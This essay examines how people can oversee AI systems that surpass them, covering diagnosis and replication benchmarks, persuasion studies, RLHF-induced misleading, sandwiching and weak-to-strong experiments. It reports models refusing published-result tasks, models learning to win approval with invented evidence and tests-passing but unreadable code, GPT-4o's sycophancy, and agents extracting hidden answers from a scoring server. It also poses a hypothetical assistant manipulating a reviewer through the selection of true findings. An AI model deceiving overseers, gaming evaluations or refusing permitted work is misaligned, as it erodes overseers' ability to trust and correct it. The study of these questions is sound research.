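In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Each case began with a short description of a patient. The physician or the system then asked questions and ordered tests, seeing the results step by step, before giving a diagnosis. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors and challenge one another's conclusions. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the main results:

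| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Physicians without reference materials scored only 22% on the hard cases. That is close to the 19.9% that The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports for Microsoft's 2025 version of the study, which barred doctors from consulting search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Giving doctors books closed part of the gap, and letting them consult colleagues might close more. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and Microsoft did not compare its system with either.

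Most of the lead came from the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases. Microsoft's panel of agents added about four points and cut the estimated cost of each case by roughly $3,000, from $8,400. The panel helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on emergency cases with or without the panel. A company that builds a general model may therefore produce, without intending to, a system that diagnoses better than a generalist working alone.

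The patients in Microsoft's study existed only as written records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when a record lacked an answer, the simulator could generate one. Libnanews also reports that clinicians reviewed the reference diagnoses for 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13 of them, or 18%. The reviewed cases may not have been typical, but if the unreviewed cases contained errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would lose nearly a fifth of the marks on them, and a system could gain marks by repeating the hospital's mistakes. This is the human simulator problem in a hospital, because grading by the records rewards agreement with the people who wrote them.

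Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, included cases of real patients at a Boston emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. The model worked from cases the hospital had already treated, so the study couldn't show whether using it would have helped patients recover better. R&D World cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. Microsoft plans a trial at the same hospital, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

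### From answering questions to doing research

Models do far worse when they carry out a whole piece of research. The 2026 AI Index reports scores below 20% on *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate entire astrophysics papers. The benchmark uses astrophysics because so much of the work relies on archived data and computation, so the lack of a laboratory does not explain the low scores.

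Later scores are still weak. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) tested ten AI systems on 93 published results from fields that include chemistry, materials science and biology. Each system received a paper and the scientific software it needed, and had to write a program that reproduced a key result. The evaluators ran the program from scratch and gave credit only for what it produced. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 results. On 71 of the 93 results, no system scored above 90%.

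There is no human score for comparison. Experts with doctoral-level training built a working solution for every task, which shows that the tasks were possible, and preparing and checking a task took them about ten hours. But they could choose papers they knew how to reproduce, so their success is not a fair comparison.

The systems lost most of their marks at the last stage, where the evidence had to support the paper's claim. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both setting up the scientific model and running it, only 53 were full reproductions. A simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers while representing the wrong physical object, and the systems often failed to notice such problems.

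One reason is that scientific papers leave out much of what their readers already know. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), a study of astronomy papers, points out that an agent can fill such a gap in several ways that all run but give different numbers. An experienced astronomer would know which one the writers meant. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Its 56 tasks come from the research of 42 physicists, and no system passed more than 46 of 168 attempts. Reviewers who read the agents' work found that the agents mostly lacked rigor and expert intuition, and that missing knowledge of physics was a smaller problem.

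Test questions also leave out some of the hardest parts of research. The question writer has already chosen a problem that has an answer and usually supplied the facts that matter. Researchers must do both themselves, and also decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. Making a test even modestly more realistic lowers scores. In *LABBench2* (2026), models had to write their own answers to biology problems and find information in files or the literature. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier version.

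Small error rates compound over many steps. A system that gets each of 20 independent steps right 90% of the time will complete all 20 only about 12% of the time. It could beat every expert on questions about single steps and still be a poor researcher.

People who use AI face a similar gap between knowledge and practice. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. This large advantage mostly disappeared in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work. Of the 77 with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial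 can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, and models have improved since.

Models are also not yet reliable at reading and weighing evidence, which is another part of research. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models' conclusions with those of published systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the good studies on a medical question. In September 2026 the best of seven recent models scored 0.411 out of 1 on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness.

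These results offer some reassurance to supporters of the original plan, since a system that can't reproduce a chemistry paper is unlikely to get far ahead of chemists while working on its own. They are less reassuring about advice, because models are strongest at answering difficult questions one at a time, and those are the answers that doctors and chemists are least able to correct.

### What it takes to check an answer

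A specialist can judge whether a new laboratory procedure looks sensible, but may have to try it to learn whether it works. Benchmarks often avoid running the experiment by treating what scientists did as the right answer. For example, the 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) come from changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%. A model that proposed a better change than the scientist's might lose marks for it, and nobody would find out without running both versions.

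Specialists acting as judges can reject good answers in the same way. Suppose a typical virologist, who gets 21% of the test questions right, judges a model that gets 50% right, and approves only the answers that match their own. Even if the model is right whenever the virologist is, the virologist will reject 29 of every 50 correct answers. A real judge would do better, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, and the model can explain its reasoning. But a convincing explanation can win approval for a wrong answer.

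The people who compare answers during training are rarely specialists in the subject, which makes both mistakes more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had models to help them. The researchers attribute this mainly to the novices' poor use of the models. They add that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate" how well language models perform.

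Experiments would settle many of these questions, but too slowly to keep up with current training. The 20,000 hours of human feedback behind InstructGPT amount to about ten years of full-time work for one person. If each answer needed a two-week experiment by one scientist, checking 10,000 answers would take about 400 years of work. Medical outcomes take even longer to check, because researchers may have to follow patients for a decade.

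A developer could test a small random sample of answers to estimate how often the usual judges are wrong. This would work well for common errors, but if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 will include no dangerous answers about 90% of the time.

### When "harmful" becomes unclear

Most developers want their models to follow some version of "do not help cause harm". In familiar cases, people recognize a harmful substance or procedure by several signs that usually agree: it is on a list of known dangers, it injures people or makes them ill, and the people affected would object if they understood what was happening. These signs may not clearly apply to some of the substances and procedures that an AI system invents.

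Models have trouble deciding which requests to refuse, even on familiar topics. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 14% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 12%, while the other eight systems refused none. All the tasks reproduced published results, so if these refusals were meant to prevent harm, at least some were probably unnecessary. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Better training and more expert advice could reduce both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse, because biosecurity specialists would agree about most of these cases.

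New substances are harder to judge, often because nobody has tested them yet. Suppose an AI system proposes a compound to protect crops. It is on no list, because nobody has ever made it. The overseers know what "poisonous" means, but they can't say whether the compound is poisonous. A toxicologist with a laboratory could find out, and until then the overseers can treat it as dangerous.

Now suppose the compound passes every safety test, but the system chose it because of an effect on soil microbes that no biologist has described. No existing expert could help, and the overseers wouldn't know which experiment to run. But they know they don't want barren fields, so if the system honestly told them that the compound would ruin the soil in 20 years, they could reject it without understanding the biology. Like the owner of the diamond, who already understands theft well enough, they need a truthful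 report.

A report on a drug's effects could leave open whether the drug harms patients. Patients on a hypothetical treatment for severe chronic pain might live as long as anyone else, do equally well on tests of memory and reasoning, and describe themselves as content. Over several years, they might also lose interest in most of the people and projects they used to care about, and not mind. Doctors usually recognize harm because a patient suffers, loses an ability or regrets the treatment. These patients would show none of those signs, but many of their families would still feel that something had gone badly wrong.

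More research could describe the change precisely without showing whether it is an injury or just one way a person's life can go. Doctors can't settle the question by asking whether patients are satisfied, because the drug may have caused the satisfaction. The best available safeguard is to ask people in advance whether they would accept such a change, but someone would first have to explain it in terms they could weigh. The case meets all three conditions of the test for an extrapolation problem if the system selected the drug using a difference between this state and ordinary contentment that no doctor can recognize.

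Overseers lack only expertise if they could say whether a compound or drug was harmful once they had every fact that the best possible expert or a completed experiment could supply. They lack a concept if, even with those facts, they still wouldn't know how to apply the word "harmful". Disagreement isn't enough to show that a concept is missing, since two doctors can mean the same thing by "harm" and differ over how much of it a cure is worth.

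By this standard, most of the difficulties in chemistry and biology look like missing expertise. Medicine probably has more questions that experts' concepts don't settle, because its goals include a good life as well as a working body. Test scores can't show how common such questions are. A benchmark needs an answer key that experts accept, so its designers leave these questions out. The virology and diagnosis results are good evidence for the third premise of the argument against waiting, that AI surpasses some of its overseers early. So far, only arguments and invented cases like the pain drug support the fourth premise, that some of these domains raise questions the overseers' concepts don't settle.

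A developer could still postpone the problem by having the model refuse whenever it is unclear whether something counts as harm. This is an easy choice for research on dangerous pathogens, because a mistaken refusal does much less harm than a mistaken answer. But refusing to develop the pain drug would leave people in severe pain, including some who would have chosen to take it after being told everything anyone could tell them.

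## Persuasion: when the overseer's judgment is what the system affects

A persuasive AI system can change its overseers' opinion of its work, which puts them in much the same position as the patients on the pain drug. Unlike skill at chemistry, which doesn't interfere with a chemist's ability to judge the results, skill at persuasion can lead overseers to approve of a system more while its work gets no better.

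### Persuasion and manipulation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasion is intentional, involves no coercion and works mainly through language. Neither definition requires the new belief to be true, so both teachers and swindlers can persuade. The requirement of intent fits AI badly, since a model can learn a phrasing that wins people over without anyone intending it.

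Manipulation has no comparably settled definition. People usually recognize it by signs that tend to occur together: the manipulator lies or hides a purpose and plays on fear or vanity, and the victim is angry when the truth comes out. An AI system could steer someone without most of these signs. It could write only true, calm sentences, yet choose each one by predicting how that particular reader would react.

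Approval is a poor check on either kind of influence. People who change their minds in a conversation approve of their new opinion whether they heard a good argument or fell for a trick. Asking them whether the system manipulated them doesn't help much, because people who were successfully manipulated will sincerely say no.

### Do models out-persuade people?

Salvi and colleagues ran 600 online debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each of the 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

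GPT-4 with this information did better than human opponents without it. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher, which means that when GPT-4 and a person were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly better than people. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information is not statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the comparison no longer looks like evidence that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

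The human debaters had no financial reason to win. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders when they succeeded. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, answered ten questions while chatting with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude when the persuader argued for the right answer, and fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

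Claude started the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. If a quiz taker stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Claude's later success rate with that person dropped from 73% to 61%. Human persuaders had no such drop. Overseers who catch a model misleading them may likewise become harder to fool, but they first have to know enough to catch it. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, so the advantage also depended on the model.

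Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited much stronger human persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The study used leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

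| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had picked the topics themselves, done about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement afterwards was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 318 people was, and none of the estimates exceeded the models'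 average.

In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Models therefore out-persuade ordinary people, paid persuaders and professionals, at least in text conversations with strangers. No one yet knows whether they would do so face to face, or against a friend or doctor the listener already trusts. But people supervise AI systems largely by reading what the systems write, so text matters most for oversight.

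### Where the advantage comes from

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell from it which mattered. But across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

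An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The study compared models and methods with one another, not with human persuaders. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

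The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's opinions. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive skill can therefore increase without larger models, and a developer who uses approval as the reward could increase it by accident.

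Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. About 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, but the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

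Listeners were bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

Much of the models' advantage seems to come from the volume of claims they make, which is somewhat reassuring for oversight. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes doesn't have time to check them all, but could check any one of them with ordinary concepts. Nothing in these experiments shows that the advantage comes from distinctions people can't grasp.

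The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 study five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

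### Learning to win approval

In all of these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models also learn to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback. Small models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Human evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

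Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers to questions before training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward model, trained on general preferences, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and quoted passages selectively. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators had time to write.

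Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that the training code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to fewer than 500, so the model could not have known the answer to most questions. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues retrained a newer model with enough of the text, its accuracy increased along with its reward. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluations. The programming result may be more reliable, although the training code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

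Wen's team replied that developers often shorten texts this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulated reviewers who have no time to read it. This is a fair defense of the reward model, since overseers of a superhuman system may also be unable to check its sources. But a superhuman system would often know the right answer, whereas this model had no way to become more accurate and could only learn to sound right. The question-answering result is therefore better evidence about systems given tasks they cannot do well than about systems that outperform humans.

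*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that answers could get higher ratings while becoming less honest. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%. On one of the study's benchmarks, the training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

A commercial product failed in a similar way after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*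 (2025) reports that the training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery people grow tired of, but not with influence that leaves them permanently pleased. OpenAI was able to correct this mistake within days because the flattery was blatant. If an update had instead made users slightly too trusting, few of them might have complained.

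### Why manipulation may not be able to wait

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith singles out manipulation as a concept that people may have to extend early. He claims that people care so much about whether others manipulate them that a future in which AI systems did it systematically would be a catastrophe. Yet people understand the concept poorly. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but people disagree about whether emotional rhetoric is.

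Carlsmith then argues that very capable systems will keep running into unclear cases, because they will be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with consumers. A system that wanted to avoid manipulating people would have to know which of its options counted as manipulation. It could often ask, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why that might fail:

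- The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand.
- There may be no time to ask.
- The answer may depend on how the system puts the question. If it can tell that one wording will get a yes and another a no, choosing the wording already raises the question of manipulation.

Postponing the problem would mean using AI to help solve it, but Carlsmith points out that most of the advanced systems people work with, even on alignment, will probably be in a position to manipulate them. These systems must therefore avoid the worst kinds of manipulation before people depend on them for research.

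Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to understand how people would extend the concept, and he worries mainly about whether it would act on that understanding. People would rely on earlier systems first, and those might lack the understanding as well.

The argument is strongest if the AI system talks freely with the people who direct the research and small differences in how it presents things can change their decisions. The argument doesn't require the system to have a plan of its own, because training on approval could produce the same behavior in a system that aims only to get its work accepted.

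### Which true finding comes first?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new monitoring method is safe to rely on. An AI research assistant has run 40 experiments, half favoring the method and half counting against it. The company's reviewer has time to read ten. The assistant describes every result accurately, but it chooses which ones to list first.

Suppose also that the reviewer starts undecided, doubles the odds that the method is safe after each favorable result, and halves them after each unfavorable one. Seeing all 40 results would leave the odds even.

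| Favorable results among the ten | Unfavorable results | Reviewer's confidence that the method is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 98% |
| 6 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 2% |

The assistant can produce almost any verdict without making a false statement. A reviewer who knew how it had chosen the ten could correct for the selection, but this reviewer treats them as typical.

If the assistant put eight favorable results first because that wins approval, nearly everyone would call it manipulation. An even split would fix this with these numbers, but results are rarely equally important. If one of the 40 reveals a fatal flaw, a random choice of ten will leave it out 75% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs the assistant to judge which results matter, and that judgment will affect the verdict.

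Now suppose the assistant has learned that this reviewer overreacts to a dramatic failure if it comes first. So it lists a minor but alarming failure tenth, and the reviewer reaches a more accurate conclusion as a result. Some people would call this good editing, while others would object that the assistant had managed the reviewer's reactions without permission.

The assistant could explain its choice and ask whether the reviewer approves. But suppose it also knows that the reviewer will agree if it mentions past mistakes, and refuse if it mentions the reviewer's right to see the worst result first. Both reasons are true and relevant, and even if the assistant gives both, it has to decide which to put first. This is Carlsmith's third difficulty, and it can arise without superintelligence if the system can predict one reviewer's responses well.

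This last version can meet all three conditions for an extrapolation problem. The ordering depends on a prediction about the reviewer that the reviewer can't make. People care whether a system informs them or steers them. The reviewer may reach the right verdict either way, so we can't tell from the outcome which the system did. The case is invented, and no experiment has shown a research assistant doing this to an expert.

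A written summary would be harder to check than a list, which a reviewer can at least scroll down. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* notes that chatbots compress many sources into one account and smooth over disagreements between them, which makes omissions harder to spot than the order of search results.

### How far reviewers can protect themselves

The effects of persuasion may be too small to matter. They fade within months, the participants mostly knew little about the topic, and few people outside a paid study will spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. The models' advantage over people was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Expert reviewers might be even harder to persuade, especially in their own field.

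But an effect doesn't need to last to matter if a reviewer approves the work the same afternoon. Suppose reviewers' confidence in a plan follows a bell curve with an average of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If anyone above 70 approves the plan, about 25% will approve. If a system raises everyone's confidence by 13 points, roughly the shift the models achieved on political questions, about 58% will. Expert reviewers' confidence might well shift less, but they would talk to the system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

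Developers can also limit reviewers' contact with the system. They could restrict the length and speed of its messages, which removed its advantage over debaters, or have reviewers read a fixed report instead of chatting. In the 2025 study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Replacing conversation with a short message would therefore remove about a third of the persuasive effect. Developers could also have two groups of reviewers read the same findings in opposite orders. If the groups reached different verdicts, the developer would know that the order mattered, without having to define manipulation.

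These precautions take little effort and would probably catch much of the system's influence. They are harder to combine with scalable oversight, because reviewers need to question the system to get its full help, and doing so exposes them to its influence again. Comparing two orderings of the findings also can't show which one was fair, or reveal a finding that the system left out of both.

Carlsmith himself also replies that recognizing the most dangerous behavior takes no subtle concept. It is plainly wrong for an AI system to lie about its motives, copy its own weights, or talk an engineer into copying them, and Leike wanted to measure the last of these in 2023. A ban on false statements would also be fairly easy to enforce, since fact-checkers can sample what a system writes. Developers should have such a ban anyway, but it wouldn't apply to the research assistant, whose statements were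 all true. It also might not make systems much less persuasive, since inventing facts didn't make them more successful.

The developer could cover more cases with a cruder rule that requires the assistant to rank findings by a standard the reviewer chose in advance, such as the size of the possible harm, and forbids it to use predictions about how the reviewer will react. This would rule out helpful reordering as well as harmful reordering, which seems acceptable while people understand manipulation so poorly. The developer would still have to verify that the assistant followed the rule, and training on approval would push the assistant to break it.

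Refusing unclear cases makes sense for dangerous pathogens but isn't possible for persuasion. A developer can keep an automated researcher away from chemistry, but not from the people who use its research, and what it tells them or leaves out will affect what they think.

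## Experiments on supervising a system that is better at the task

Researchers can test how well people supervise a more skilled system before anyone depends on one for alignment research. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed practicing on "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that could beat some group of people at a task. For example, a model might answer health questions better than strangers on an internet forum, even if doctors would still do better.

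One of Cotra's examples was GPT-3, which had absorbed far more medical research than any clinician, along with much outdated and false material. It tended to imitate an ordinary internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Most people asking it for advice knew less medicine than the model, so they couldn't simply mark its answers right or wrong.

### Sandwiching

Cotra's basic design places the model's skill between that of two groups of people, hence the name "sandwiching":

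1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than ordinary people but not as well as experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They can use any technique they like, but no help from experts.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task well.
4. Experts judge whether they are right.
5. If they are wrong, researchers improve the technique and try again.

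Researchers want a technique that works the first time, before any expert has looked at the results. If it keeps working the first time across many tasks and with more capable models, they have some reason to trust it where no expert exists.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the idea, in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

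| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit on the stories) | 90% | 94% |

People who used the model did better than unaided people or the model alone. Individually, they closed a little over half the gap between unaided participants and experts on the exams, and slightly more on the stories.

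Participants did this by cross-examining the model. They asked for facts and definitions before an answer, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. They thought the model was less helpful on questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to invent things. This is only their impression, but it suggests that cross-examination works less well on fuzzy tasks.

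The experiment was small, with ten participants and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who had done much better than the rest without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a superhuman system would not. Even with this feedback, their combined vote expressed the highest possible confidence on 84 of the exam questions and was wrong on about 16 of them.

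Sandwiching also stops working once the model is better than the experts. That has already happened on the written virology questions, where there may be nobody who can act as the upper group. Researchers can still sandwich the same model on tasks it does less well, such as reproducing a scientific paper, but they must assume that a technique that works on those tasks will also work where the model is strongest.

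### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers can also replace the non-experts with a small AI model that supervises a larger one. Burns and colleagues introduced this approach at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The term refers to what a stronger model learns beyond the quality of the weaker supervision it was trained on. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

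1. Train a small model on correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best that perfect supervision could have achieved.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the large model covers:

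performance gap recovered = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

For example, if the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels reaches 72%, the result is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A result of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

The result depends on the ceiling as much as on the achieved score. With a ceiling of 100% instead of 80%, the same 72% would give a result of only 0.3. To find the ceiling, researchers need correct answers for training, and more of them to grade all three models. In an experiment, they have these answers and hide them from the large model. If no human knows the answers, researchers can't calculate any of the three scores or tell whether the large model has corrected its supervisor's mistakes or copied them.

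### How a student can surpass its teacher

A supervisor might label 1,000 answers and get 200 wrong. If the errors are random, the large model can't easily learn to predict them, but it may have already learned a rule in its earlier training that explains the other 800 labels. If so, it applies that rule and gets many answers right that its supervisor got wrong.

If the 200 errors are all long, confident answers that the supervisor wrongly approved, the large model can learn to produce long, confident answers. Human errors often follow this sort of pattern, as when evaluators accepted wrong answers because the evidence looked convincing. A large language model is also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which may make people's mistakes easier for it to predict than a small network's.

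Burns and colleagues studied this kind of imitation and tried to reduce it by adding a training term that strengthens the large model's confidence in its own predictions, so that they can differ from its supervisor's. This improved results on most of the 22 language tasks they tested. The added term helps when the large model's predictions are better than the supervisor's, but it could just as easily reinforce bad predictions.

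The benefits also shrink as the supervisor falls further behind. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image classification, large models recovered much of the gap between their supervisor and the performance ceiling when that gap was small, and steadily less of it as it widened. If the same is true of people, this approach will help them least in the domains where a jagged system is furthest ahead of them.

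*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, concludes that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. AI help doesn't always improve calibration. When people used the model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exams.

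### Automating the research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. The task was to train a model with 4 billion parameters to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, using labels from a model with half a billion parameters. Each agent had a separate workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a server that scored its ideas. The agents received vague and slightly different starting points, then chose their own hypotheses and ran their own experiments.

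Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents had far more working time than the two people, but at $22 an hour a developer can easily afford that.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. One, which recovered 0.78, estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each example and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives odds of 3 to 1 that answer A is better than B, while the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on similar examples. The teacher's label favors B by odds of 1.5 to 1, so the combined odds favor A by 3 / 1.5, or 2 to 1. The strong model then trains on a label that leans toward A, even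 though the teacher chose B, and the process repeats with the improved model.

The agents' methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much weaker on code.

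A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the method that had scored 0.78. They think it failed because the model's preferences between answers were too weak. In the example above, if the strong model had no preference between A and B, the combined odds would be 1.5 to 1 for B, and the method would repeat the teacher's label. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences, so a better one might work.

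The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and stopped using the teacher's labels. On code, another was supposed to judge programs but ran them to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. However, the agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so the score of 0.97 may partly reflect tuning to the test. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks.

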